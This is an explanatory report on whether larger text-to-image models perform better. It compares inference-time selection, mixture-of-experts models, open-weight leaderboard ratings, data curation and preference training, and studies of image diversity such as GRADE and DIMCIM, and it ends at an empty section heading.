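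In human evaluations, the original model scored 5.5 to 6.5 percentage points below the tuned model, even when an automatic picker chose the original model's picture from 16 and the tuned model made only one. The gap was about twice as large in one check that used a detector similar to the one used in the tuning, but there was no gap when a vision-language model similar to the picker judged the pictures. Studies of selection that rely on a single automatic judge could therefore overstate or understate such gaps.

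Generating sixteen candidates also takes about 16 times as much computation as generating one picture with the tuned model. Bhatnagar estimates that the tuned model saves enough computation over about 134,000 prompts to make up for 1,000 hours of tuning on one graphics processor. For some prompts, no realistic number of attempts with the original model was enough. The tuned model solved 20 prompts that the original failed in 128 tries, and the original solved only half of those with 1,024 tries.

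### A small model with selection against a large one

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare size and selection most directly in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. They select among several pictures from PixArt-Σ, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and compare the results with pictures from the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev on the 200 DrawBench prompts. Compute is measured relative to one FLUX picture, and the last column is Gemini 1.5 Flash's rating out of 100.

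| Model | Compute | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, one picture | 1 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| PixArt-Σ with selection | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 84.7 |
| PixArt-Σ with selection | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 85.6 |
| PixArt-Σ with selection | 2.59 | 0.73 | 1.15 | 87.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev, best of 96 | about 96 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

With less than a tenth of the compute, PixArt-Σ, the smaller model, matched FLUX on two scores and was slightly ahead on the third. Only Gemini's rating is independent of the verifier used to select the pictures, which combined CLIPScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score. PixArt-Σ led by 1.3 points on Gemini's rating, and using almost 30 times as much compute added only another 1.3. When there is enough compute to generate several FLUX pictures, the verifier should select from those too, but the table has no such result at a similar level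 of compute.

Selection helps a small model match a larger one only if the small model is good enough to begin with. Ma and colleagues tested three sizes of SiT, a family of transformers that generate pictures from category labels. At low compute budgets, the middle size with selection beat the largest without it. The smallest started too far behind for selection to make up the difference.

Selection can work even better with autoregressive generators, according to *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025). The generator tested, Infinity, builds a picture in 13 stages from coarse to fine. After each stage, beam search completes several versions, scores them and continues only from the best partial pictures. Because the versions share their early stages, comparing 195 pictures takes 1,365 runs of the network instead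 of 2,535.

With beam search, the 2-billion-parameter Infinity beat the published results for FLUX.1-dev with selection in all six categories of T2I-CompBench, which tests attributes, positions and counts. Those FLUX results used the combined verifier. Ma and colleagues had got better FLUX results with ImageReward alone, and compared with those, Infinity still leads for positions (0.36 to 0.32) but not for colours or counting.

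Infinity also has an 8-billion-parameter version, which allows a comparison within one family. On DrawBench, single pictures from the 8-billion-parameter model had an ImageReward of 1.14. Selecting among 390 pictures from the 2-billion-parameter model gave an ImageReward of 1.68 when the selection used ImageReward itself, but only 1.16 when it used CLIPScore. Selection therefore brought the small model roughly level with the large one on a score that did not guide the search. This took 2,730 runs of the smaller network, compared with 13 of the larger. Even if each run of the larger network takes four times as much compute, the smaller model needed about 50 times as much compute in total.

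The benefit of generating more candidates also shrinks quickly. Riise and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each prompt and found that the expected best score rises with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 candidates to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. Selecting for one score can also lower others. When Ma and colleagues selected FLUX pictures for their aesthetic score, CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.69.

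As generation gets faster, judging takes up a larger share of the running time. Infinity needed about 800 milliseconds per picture. A 7-billion-parameter judge added 500 milliseconds and ImageReward only 25, but the larger judge was much better at checking positions. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) aims to reduce judging time for models that generate in a single step, using a verifier that works on latents. At equal running time, this verifier improved GenEval scores over a standard one by 3.1% when choosing between two pictures, but by only 0.5% when choosing among six.

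### More parameters without more computation

A mixture-of-experts model can gain parameters with little extra computation per step. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations*, by a team at NVIDIA and the University of Toronto, tests how much these extra parameters help.

One study trained text-to-image models with 0.17 to 1.1 billion active parameters and increased the number of experts from 16 to 512. Adding experts barely changed the number of active parameters in each model, but it raised the total in the largest from 1.3 to 11.2 billion. The loss fell until there were about 128 experts, then stopped improving. The router was still using all the experts, so idle experts were not the cause.

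The plateau disappeared when the team also trained the denoiser's internal features to resemble those of DINOv2. In models that generate from category labels, this training made the experts specialise, so pictures of different classes used largely different experts. In one such model, increasing the number of experts from 256 to 1,024 lowered FID from 13.8 to 11.4 with this training, but left it at about 25 without it.

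With this extra training, a text-to-image model with 512 experts matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with about 3.4 times the compute. The ordinary models were trained on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so their training compute grew with the square of their size. An ordinary model trained with 3.4 times the compute is therefore only about 1.8 times as large, even though the mixture-of-experts models had 10 to 13 times as many total parameters as active ones. FID measurements on category-labelled pictures agree well with this estimate, with the mixture-of-experts models matching ordinary ones that needed 1.9 to 2 times the computation per picture.

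Adding parameters therefore improves image quality even when the computation per step hardly changes, but an inactive parameter helps far less than an active one. At two bytes per parameter, the 11.2-billion-parameter model also needs about 22 gigabytes of memory, ten times as much as an ordinary model with 1.1 billion parameters. The computational savings are measured in operations, and actual running time also depends on how efficiently the hardware handles the experts.

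After training on more data and final tuning, the largest model scored 56.1 on Qwen-Image-Bench, compared with 49.1 for the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image. It takes 100 steps to generate a picture, compared with Qwen-Image's 50, but needs about a ninth of the computation, judging by active parameters and image tokens. Differences in data and tuning may explain much of its lead. The experiments tested models with at most 1.1 billion active parameters, so it is uncertain whether a denoiser as large as Qwen-Image's would benefit as much from extra experts.

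## Size and ranking among released models

Most controlled experiments test denoisers with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so evidence on larger ones comes mainly from released products. These products differ in data, captions, tuning and prompt handling as well as in size. If size mattered more than everything else combined, the largest models would still rank highest.

### The leading models have no published size

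Closed models lead both large public vote rankings. In the art category of Arena (2026), OpenAI held five of the top six places on 29 November, with GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst first at 1,422 points. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 came fourth. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, covering releases up to September 2026, had three OpenAI models at the top, followed by models from SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Google. On both sites, the highest-ranked open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, which ranked 18th on Artificial Analysis.

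Developers of closed models generally keep parameter counts secret, so only open-weight models allow a test of whether size predicts rank. Google disclosed neither the size nor the architecture of Nano Banana Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Price cannot be used in place of size, since Meta's Muse Image costs $10 per thousand images and ranks seventh on Artificial Analysis, while Recraft V4 Pro costs $250 and ranks 55th.

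### Size against rank in open-weight models

The ratings in the next table come from Artificial Analysis, which converts blind votes into Elo ratings and sets FLUX.2 dev at 1,000. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with an 80-point lead wins about 61% of votes, and a 150-point lead raises that to about 70%. The fidelity column gives the English alignment score from OneIG-Bench, as reported by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*.

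| Model | Released | Parameters | Fidelity | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Sep 2026 | 7B | – | 1,035 |
| FLUX.2 dev | Nov 2025 | 32B | – | 1,000 |
| Qwen-Image, December update | Dec 2025 | 20B | 0.876 | 998 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct | Jan 2026 | 80B (13B active) | – | 994 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | Jan 2026 | 9B | 0.887 | 941 |
| Z-Image Turbo | Dec 2025 | 6B | 0.840 | 941 |
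| ERNIE-Image Turbo | Apr 2026 | 8B | 0.880 | 923 |
| GLM-Image | Jan 2026 | 16B | 0.805 | 889 |
| Qwen-Image, original | Aug 2025 | 20B | 0.882 | 888 |
| Infinity 8B | Feb 2025 | 8B | – | 874 |
| HiDream-I1-Dev | Apr 2025 | 17B | – | 873 |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | Jan 2026 | 4B | – | 861 |
| LongCat-Image | Dec 2025 | 6B | – | 859 |
| Lumina Image 2.0 | Jan 2025 | 2.6B | – | 781 |
| Sana Sprint | Mar 2025 | 1.6B | – | 753 |

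The table is a selection of models and omits, for example, Ideogram 4.0, which would come second with 1,011 points. If the two versions of Qwen-Image count as one model, represented by the December update, the rank correlation between size and rating is 0.67, where 1 means identical orders. Much of this correlation comes from the ends of the table. The two smallest models are at the bottom, and they are also among the oldest. For the ten models between 4 and 20 billion parameters, the correlation is 0.31, or 0.10 if the original Qwen-Image is used instead of the update. With only ten models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

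Size does not predict the fidelity scores either. Of the six models with a score, the best has 9 billion parameters and the worst, GLM-Image, has 16 billion, according to The Decoder's article on Qwen-Image-2.0.

Text encoders also differ widely in size. The University of Virginia's *Image generation guide* (2026) lists FLUX.2 dev at 32 billion parameters, and its text encoder, the language model Mistral Small, has another 24 billion. Qwen-Image's encoder has 7 billion and ERNIE-Image's has 3 billion, yet ERNIE-Image rates higher than the original Qwen-Image. The amount of training data cannot be compared because few developers besides Tencent disclose it.

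Alibaba's models give the clearest example of a small model overtaking a large one. Qwen-Image-2.1 has about a third of the parameters of the original Qwen-Image and rates 147 points higher, enough to win about 70% of votes between them. The whole system, including its encoder, probably shrank by less. Qwen-Image-2.0, the release in between, paired a 7-billion-parameter denoiser with an 8-billion-parameter encoder, according to lablab.ai's *Qwen-Image-2.0*. That makes a total of about 15 billion parameters, compared with 27 billion for the original.

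Alibaba also says that its 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-Image-2.1, beats Google's Nano Banana 2.0 on internal benchmarks (Martindale, 2026, *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*). On Artificial Analysis, however, Google's model leads by 89 points. In the prompt-rewriting experiments, Qwen-Image-2.1 narrowly beat Google's model only when a 397-billion-parameter model rewrote the prompts.

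### Rankings move while the models stay the same

Two models can switch places in a ranking even if neither has a new version. In an early Artificial Analysis ranking reported by AIGazine, Z-Image Turbo led all open-weight models with 1,160 points, ahead of FLUX.2 dev with 1,147 and HunyuanImage 3.0 with 1,110. In the later ranking, Z-Image Turbo is 59 points behind FLUX.2 dev and 3 points behind HunyuanImage 3.0. Around June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked ERNIE-Image third among open-weight models. By September, two older models, FLUX.2 dev and Z-Image Turbo, ranked above it.

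Artificial Analysis changed its rating scale between these versions, so only the order of the models is comparable. Different prompts, voters or calculations could explain the reversals. Ratings can also depend on how a model is run. HunyuanImage 3.0 rates 944 under its plain name but 985 when Tencent's cloud service runs it, perhaps because the service uses other settings or rewrites prompts. Gaps of a few dozen points between developers are therefore weak evidence about the effect of model size.

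### What size adds within one developer's line

Comparing two models from the same developer and generation removes some of these differences. In each pair below, voters on Artificial Analysis preferred the larger model.

| Pair | Parameters | Ratings | Lead of the larger | Lead per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Large and Medium | 8B and 2B | 838 and 720 | 118 | 59 |
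| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Medium | 8B and 2.5B | 839 and 759 | 80 | 48 |
| FLUX.2 klein Base | 9B and 4B | 902 and 793 | 109 | 93 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 9B and 4B | 941 and 861 | 80 | 68 |

These leads are several times the margin of error, which is about 10 points for each rating. If these pairs are typical, a developer who doubles a model's size can expect the larger version to win roughly 57% to 63% of votes against the smaller one. However, the pairs don't isolate the effect of size, because the larger model may also have received more training or a better text encoder.

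The gain may shrink at larger sizes. FLUX.2 dev has about three and a half times the parameters of klein 9B and leads it by 59 points, or about 32 per doubling. But dev and klein are separate products, so differences in training could explain the smaller gain. Two faster, cheaper versions of dev offered by the hosting company Fal lose little of that lead, with ratings of 998 and 984.

Votes may also reflect benefits that a fidelity test misses. Kamath and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and the much larger 3.5 Large tied on GenEval's automatic score, although Liu and colleagues list 0.62 for Medium and 0.71 for Large. In Artificial Analysis's vote-based ranking, 3.5 Large leads by 119 points, but the newer model's training may have contributed to that gap.

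### ERNIE-Image and the case for better data

Liu and colleagues at Baidu argue that better use of training data can improve a model more than extra parameters can. They write that their 8-billion-parameter ERNIE-Image challenges "the scaling law of model size". Their main evidence is a human evaluation on prompts based on user feedback. Participants marked each picture pass or fail on seven criteria without knowing which model had made it. The overall score is the sum of the pass rates on every criterion except knowledge accuracy.

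| Model | Parameters | Baidu's human test (out of 6) | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2.0 | not disclosed | 5.39 | 1,124 |
| ERNIE-Image | 8B | 5.07 | 913 |
| Qwen-Image, December update | 20B | 4.78 | 998 |
| ERNIE-Image Turbo | 8B | 4.65 | 923 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | 9B | 4.59 | 941 |
| Z-Image Turbo | 6B | 4.56 | 941 |
| Qwen-Image, original | 20B | 4.52 | 888 |

Public votes partly support the claim. ERNIE-Image rates 25 points above the original Qwen-Image, a model two and a half times its size, which is enough to win about 54% of votes between the two. But the December update of Qwen-Image rates 85 points above ERNIE-Image, although Baidu's test placed it well below. Baidu's test prompts focus on photography, advertising posters and graphic design, which may suit ERNIE-Image better.

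In Baidu's test, ERNIE-Image's largest advantages over the original Qwen-Image were in style (84.8% of pictures passed, compared with 72.3%), physical consistency and aesthetic design. On knowledge accuracy, 95.2% of its pictures passed, slightly fewer than the 95.8% for Qwen-Image's December update. This counts somewhat against the team's view that detailed captions early in training give the model much richer knowledge of the world.

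Liu and colleagues compare finished models, so their report does not test the claim about data. That would require comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary data or a larger one trained on Baidu's, and the report has neither. ERNIE-Image does show that a model with fewer than 20 billion parameters can match the original Qwen-Image. A 20-billion-parameter model trained on the same carefully selected images might be better still, as the scaling laws predict when there is enough compute.

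### A 3-billion-parameter model and unequal tests

*Know, Then Draw* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller competitor, with roughly 3 billion parameters. It scored 0.86 on GenEval and 87.78 on DPG-Bench, almost level with the original Qwen-Image's 0.87 and 88.32. Training took about 6,600 hours on H100 graphics processors, which the team estimates is 1/48 of the compute used to train Z-Image's base model.

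The test procedure favoured the small model. Mao and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the test prompts, then chose among the versions by their test scores, with the random seeds fixed. Choosing after seeing the results raises a score even if no wording is better. For example, if two wordings each have an independent 70% chance of giving a correct picture, keeping whichever works gives a correct picture 91% of the time. The team does not report how many versions it compared or the scores without selection, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

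The competitors' scores also come from different procedures. Both technical reports list GenEval results for several of the same models.

| Model | Parameters | GenEval in Liu and colleagues | GenEval in Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2B | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12B | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Z-Image Turbo | 6B | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| HiDream-I1-Full | 17B | 0.83 | 0.83 |
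| Qwen-Image | 20B | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The 3-billion-parameter model beats FLUX.1-dev by 0.20 with the first set of scores and by 0.04 with the second. About half of FLUX.1-dev's increase comes from its position score, which rises from 0.22 to 0.68. Rewritten prompts are the likely cause, since a rewriter can spell out the layout. Rewriting does not help every model, though. ERNIE-Image scored 0.89 on the original prompts and 0.87 with its own rewriter. Its alignment score on OneIG-Bench also fell, from 0.891 to 0.868, while its reasoning score rose from 0.295 to 0.357.

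The size of the small model is also uncertain. It consists of an autoregressive network and a diffusion renderer. Elsewhere in the paper, networks of the same width and depth have 1.76 and 2.03 billion parameters, or about 3.8 billion together. The frozen text encoder is a 4-billion-parameter language model, and the prompt rewriter adds more parameters.

Mao and colleagues' controlled experiments are better evidence that training can substitute for size. They trained generators of about 400 million parameters in four ways, each on the same number of images. Their preferred method first trains an autoregressive network to predict image codes from captions, then freezes that network and adds diffusion layers that turn the codes into pixels.

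| Training method | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion on pixels | 61.2 | 62.6 |
| Diffusion on latents | 57.3 | 64.3 |
| Diffusion on latents, then on pixels | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| Autoregressive codes, then diffusion on pixels | 65.5 | 71.1 |

The 4.3-point lead over plain pixel diffusion on GenEval could be due to chance, because the test uses one image for each of 553 prompts. The lead on DPG-Bench is more convincing.

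The choice of codes made an even larger difference. With the same generator size and training images, codes designed to reconstruct pictures accurately gave a GenEval score of 54.7. Codes built from the features of a model that answers questions about pictures scored 65.5, although they reconstructed pictures far less accurately. A network seems to learn more that helps it follow prompts when it has to predict what a picture contains instead of its exact appearance.

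Mao and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to both methods. In these fits, the loss with unlimited parameters and data was 0.0701 for the two-stage method and 0.0788 for pixel diffusion alone. If this held in practice, pixel diffusion alone could not match the two-stage method at any size. But the two losses are not quite comparable, because during training the renderer receives codes extracted from the image it has to restore, which makes its task easier.

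### Captions, curation and preference training

Published experiments isolate the effect of captions better than the effect of curation. In the Amazon team's U-Net experiments, machine-written captions improved a small denoiser about as much as making it larger would have. Recent developers have used more varied captions. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes separate kinds of captions for general scenes, dense text, background knowledge and diagrams, with the diagram captions listing objects and their relations. Baidu's team also had a language model turn detailed captions into short keywords, requests and instructions, so that the training prompts resembled what users type.

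Curation means choosing which images a model trains on and how often. Baidu's pipeline sorts images into 10,000 categories, which keeps common subjects from crowding out rare ones. It then favours categories with better-looking images, and the better-looking images within each category. The Qwen-Image-2.0 pipeline starts with basic filters for damaged files, duplicates and mismatched captions, and adds filters for visual appeal and compression damage only when training reaches 1,024 pixels.

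This selection depends on a program that scores images on appearance. Liu and colleagues found that existing scorers had strong biases, such as overrating black-and-white photographs or casual snapshots. They trained their own on human comparisons and tested it on 1,000 images. Its rank correlation with human judgements was 0.74, compared with 0.45 for the best alternative and 0.29 for a widely used older scorer. Part of this lead is expected, because the same comparison method produced both its training data and the test data.

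A better scorer should select better-looking training images, but Baidu doesn't report how this affected ERNIE-Image's pictures. The Amazon team's models followed prompts as well when trained on filtered images as when trained on the much larger unfiltered set, but the test didn't measure appearance, which filtering could still improve.

Preference training comes last. Baidu used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one preferred by people and one rejected. Let d be the denoiser's squared error on the preferred picture minus its error on the rejected one. Training minimises

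L = −log σ(−β(d_model − d_ref))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β sets the strength, and d_ref comes from a frozen copy of the model. The loss falls as the model gets better at denoising the preferred picture relative to the rejected one. The model can also lower it by getting steadily worse at rejected pictures, which eventually ruins its output. Baidu therefore added 0.35 times the error on preferred pictures and 0.15 times the error on rejected ones to the loss. The team says that a few training steps were enough, but it reports no scores from before and after.

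Comparing two releases of the same size is the closest thing to a before-and-after test for large models. In the next table, "Turbo" marks versions that need fewer denoising steps, and the klein Base models lack the final distillation.

| Earlier or base version | Later or faster version | Change in Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, original | December update | +110 |
| FLUX.2 klein Base 4B | FLUX.2 klein 4B | +68 |
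| Z-Image Base | Z-Image Turbo | +65 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct | +50 |
| FLUX.2 klein Base 9B | FLUX.2 klein 9B | +39 |
| ERNIE-Image | ERNIE-Image Turbo | +10 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | −11 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Large | Stable Diffusion 3 Large Turbo | −117 |

Several of these gains are as large as the gain from doubling a model's size in the earlier pairs. Each reflects combined changes in data, distillation and tuning, so none isolates the effect of preference training. The final training stage can also cancel the benefit of a larger model. Stable Diffusion 3 Large Turbo is rated 721, one point above Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has a quarter as many parameters.

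## Whether larger models produce less varied images

Preference votes compare one picture from each model, so the rankings don't measure how much a model's pictures resemble one another. Someone who asks for "a cookie" ten times may get ten excellent pictures of the same round cookie. The prompt leaves the shape, colour and topping for the model to choose. Default diversity is the variety of attributes a model produces for underspecified prompts like this one. It is separate from the ability to produce a variant on request, since a model that draws only round cookies by default may still draw a star-shaped one well when asked.

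Two studies found less default diversity in larger models. But both compared released models, which may differ in guidance and tuning as well as size, and those differences can affect variety at least as much.

### How GRADE scores variety

In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) chose 100 everyday concepts, such as cookies, suitcases and teapots. For each one, a language model wrote three prompts with a familiar setting ("a cookie during Christmas festivities") and three with an odd one ("a cookie in a volcano crater"). It also wrote about four questions per concept, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?", with a list of possible answers. Twelve image models each made 100 pictures per prompt, 720,000 in all, and GPT-4o answered the questions from the pictures. In a check of 1,000 images, its answers matched the majority of three human raters 90% of the time.

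The score is the normalised entropy of the answers:

GRADE = −Σ p_i·log₂ p_i / log₂ k

Here p_i is the share of pictures with the i-th value and k is the number of values on the list. The score is 0 if every picture has the same value and 1 if all values appear equally often. Suppose the list has four shapes, and a model draws 80% of its cookies round, 20% square and none in the other two shapes. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. Four equally common shapes would give 2 bits, so the score is 0.72/2 = 0.36.

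If the list had only two shapes, the same pictures would score 0.72. GRADE scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same lists. A score of 1 is also an odd target, since a model would have to draw as many sloth bears as grizzly bears to reach it. The averages hide large differences between attributes. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.78 for the colours of cars in a dealership but 0 for whether rugs in a palace had a pattern, because every rug had one.

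### Twelve models and the case for inverse scaling

The first column of scores combines the six prompts for each concept, and the second treats each prompt separately.

| Model | Denoiser | All prompts together | Single prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.9B | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.9B | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.9B | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| DeepFloyd M | smallest of three | 0.64 | 0.49 |
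| DeepFloyd L | middle | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| DeepFloyd XL | largest | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| SDXL | 2.4B | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| SDXL-LCM | 2.4B | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2.4B | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2B | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 12B | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12B | 0.47 | 0.32 |

With all prompts together, the Pearson correlation between denoiser size and score is −0.70, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, is −0.84. Rassin and colleagues call this an inverse-scaling law but make no causal claim, because the sample is small and the models differ in data and architecture.

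That caution is justified. The twelve models have only about seven distinct sizes, since several are versions of the same network, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it would be from twelve separate points. Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL are similar in size, yet their scores differ by 0.12, most of the table's 0.17 range. FLUX.1-dev has six times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion 3 but the same score. SDXL's distilled Turbo version is the same size as SDXL but scores 0.07 lower. The other few-step version, SDXL-LCM, scores only 0.01 lower, so using fewer steps does not always reduce variety much.

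The three DeepFloyd models are the closest to a controlled family in this test. Their scores fall by 0.03 from the smallest model to the largest, but each score has a standard error of just under 0.02, and the difference between L and XL is not statistically significant. On single prompts, which provide many more distributions to average, all three models differ significantly. A small loss of variety with size is therefore plausible. However, the team ran every model at its software library's default settings. If the three DeepFloyd models share a default guidance scale, and larger models need less guidance, as in the ABRA family, the largest may have lost some variety because its guidance was too strong.

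GRADE diversity scores correlate even more strongly with prompt fidelity than with model size. GPT-4o could not match some pictures to any answer on the list, usually because the requested object was missing. Models with more of these failures had higher diversity scores (Pearson correlation 0.80, Spearman 0.94). GRADE excludes the failures from its score, so pictures of the wrong object do not raise it directly. However, a model that follows prompts loosely may also draw the right object in odd shapes and materials, which would raise its score. The larger models in the table are mostly newer and better at following prompts, and twelve models are too few to separate the effects of size, age and prompt fidelity.

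The differences between models are also smaller than the correlations may suggest. Stable Diffusion 1.1 and FLUX.1-dev are near opposite ends of the table, yet on average, changing an attribute in about 22% of one model's pictures would match the other's mix of attributes.

### Drawing variety by default and on request

DIMCIM, the test that Teotia and colleagues developed at Meta, measures both default diversity and the ability to produce variants on request. It covers 30 kinds of object from COCO and 494 attributes. The 930 plain prompts leave attributes open, as in "A table in a living room", while 14,641 detailed ones each add an attribute, such as "metal". VQAScore then rates every picture for every attribute of the relevant type. For each attribute a, the team calculates

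S(a) = mean score for a − mean score for the other attributes of the same type

The two summary measures are

Does-It = 1 − average of |S(a)| on plain prompts

Can-It = average of S(a) on prompts that ask for a

If pictures of tables from a plain prompt averaged 0.9 for wood and 0.1 each for metal and glass, S would be 0.8 for wood and −0.4 for each of the others. The average absolute value of S would be 0.53, so Does-It would be 0.47. If all three materials averaged 0.3, Does-It would be 1.

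Does-It could favour poor models. If the tables are drawn so badly that VQAScore gives every material the same low score, Does-It is also 1, even though the pictures show no real variety, while Can-It is 0. Clearer pictures can therefore lower Does-It and raise Can-It even if the mix of materials stays the same, which may explain some of the trade-off between the two measures.

The next table includes Flow-Int, Meta's unreleased model, at three guidance scales. The parameter count of 1.5 billion for Stable Diffusion 2.1 apparently includes more than its denoiser.

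| Model | Parameters | Guidance scale | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.5B | 7.5 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9B | 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.261 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9B | 5.0 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9B | 7.5 | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1B | 7.5 | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12B | 7.5 | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues conclude that as models grow from 1.5 to 8.1 billion parameters, they trade default diversity for a better ability to produce requested variants. Over that range, the Does-It score, which measures default diversity, falls by 0.016, and the Can-It score, which measures diversity on request, rises by 0.075. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has almost the same Does-It score as the smaller Flow-Int and a Can-It score 0.059 higher, so a model can be better at producing requested variants without being much less diverse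 by default. FLUX.1-dev is even larger but scores lower than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on both measures.

Guidance produces the same trade-off within a single model. Raising Flow-Int's guidance scale from 2.0 to 7.5 raises Can-It by 0.054 but lowers Does-It by 0.037, which is more than the 0.030 gap between the 1.5- and 12-billion-parameter models. Strong guidance probably favours typical examples over unusual ones. The main comparison used a scale of 7.5 for every model, which may have been too high for the larger ones. A fairer test would plot Does-It against Can-It over a range of scales for each model size.

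A model with a high average Can-It score can still fail on particular prompts. FLUX.1-dev was worse than smaller models at drawing boats on land and dogs with curly hair, while Flow-Int had trouble with convertible cars. All four models tended to include blankets and pillows when the prompt asked for a bed without them, which is some evidence that even 12 billion parameters are not enough to solve negation. A model can also struggle to produce an attribute on request even though it produces it by default. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings when the prompt did not specify the wings' position, but struggled when the prompt asked for closed wings.

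DIMCIM excludes people, so it cannot show whether larger models depict a narrower range of them.

### Size and variety in newer models

*OneIG-Bench* (2025) measures how much pictures from the same prompt differ overall. It scores every pair of pictures with DreamSim, a network that measures visual similarity, then subtracts each score from 1 and averages the results. Unlike GRADE, it doesn't rely on a list of attributes, so it counts differences in background, viewpoint and composition even if no one listed them.

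The benchmark includes two model families with more than one size. SANA-1.5 scores 0.222 with 1.6 billion parameters and 0.216 with 4.8 billion. Show-o2, which also interprets images, scores 0.186 with 1.5 billion and 0.177 with 7 billion. The decline for SANA comes from prompts of fewer than 30 words, where the score falls from 0.284 to 0.264. On prompts of 30 to 60 words, it rises slightly, from 0.177 to 0.181. This pattern would make sense if size mainly affects details that the prompt leaves open. But the differences are small and reported without margins of error, so they could be due to chance.

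*OneIG-Bench* and the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* give scores for many released models. Across 13 open models with denoisers of 0.9 to 20 billion parameters, excluding updates and few-step versions, the rank correlation between size and diversity is −0.56. Most of this correlation comes from the three smallest models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the smaller SANA and SDXL. Among the ten models with 2.6 billion parameters or more, the correlation is −0.21, indistinguishable from zero.

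A high diversity score can also mean that a model's images do not follow the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the highest diversity in the original benchmark, at 0.429, but an alignment score of only 0.565. *OneIG-Bench* therefore recommends comparing the diversity of models with similar alignment. Kolors 2.0 and HiDream-I1-Full have nearly equal alignment scores, 0.820 and 0.829, but diversity scores of 0.300 and 0.186. So good prompt fidelity does not require uniform images, at least at this level of alignment. Low diversity is still common. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), which describes a mixture-of-experts generator, lists the model's score of 0.193 as a known limitation, and the original Qwen-Image scores almost the same, 0.197.

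### Variety in the training data

Part of the uniformity comes from the training data. People rarely write "yellow banana" under a photograph of a yellow banana, because the colour seems too obvious to mention. Most pictures captioned only "banana" therefore show yellow ones, and a model trained on them learns to draw yellow bananas unless the prompt specifies another colour.

Rassin and colleagues tested this with LAION, the public collection of web images used to train the early versions of Stable Diffusion. For 50 combinations of concept and attribute, they gathered up to 150 captions that named the concept but didn't specify the attribute. They scored the original images, then used the models to generate 20 images from each caption.

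| Model | GRADE score of LAION images | GRADE score of generated images | Correlation of attribute shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The correlations were lower, at 0.61 to 0.72, when the models used prompts from the main test instead of LAION captions. That is still a fairly close match, given that the prompts included unusual settings such as volcano craters.

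DIMCIM gave a similar result with a version of Flow-Int trained only on CC12M, a public collection of captioned web images. Across all the concepts and attributes tested, the balance in generated pictures correlated at 0.85 with the balance in the training images. One exception was flying birds, which were fairly common in the training images, though the model mostly drew perched ones. Adding varied training images may therefore not always make the output varied.

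These comparisons explain the scores of early models better than the low scores of newer ones. The early Stable Diffusion models, with about 0.9 billion parameters, already produced images almost as varied as LAION's. A model that learned the same data perfectly would reproduce its variety, so extra parameters alone should not lower the score far below the data's. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev scored 0.47 on the main test, but GRADE did not compare either model with its own training data. Less varied training data, stronger guidance or later tuning could each have lowered their scores.

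### How reward training makes pictures more alike

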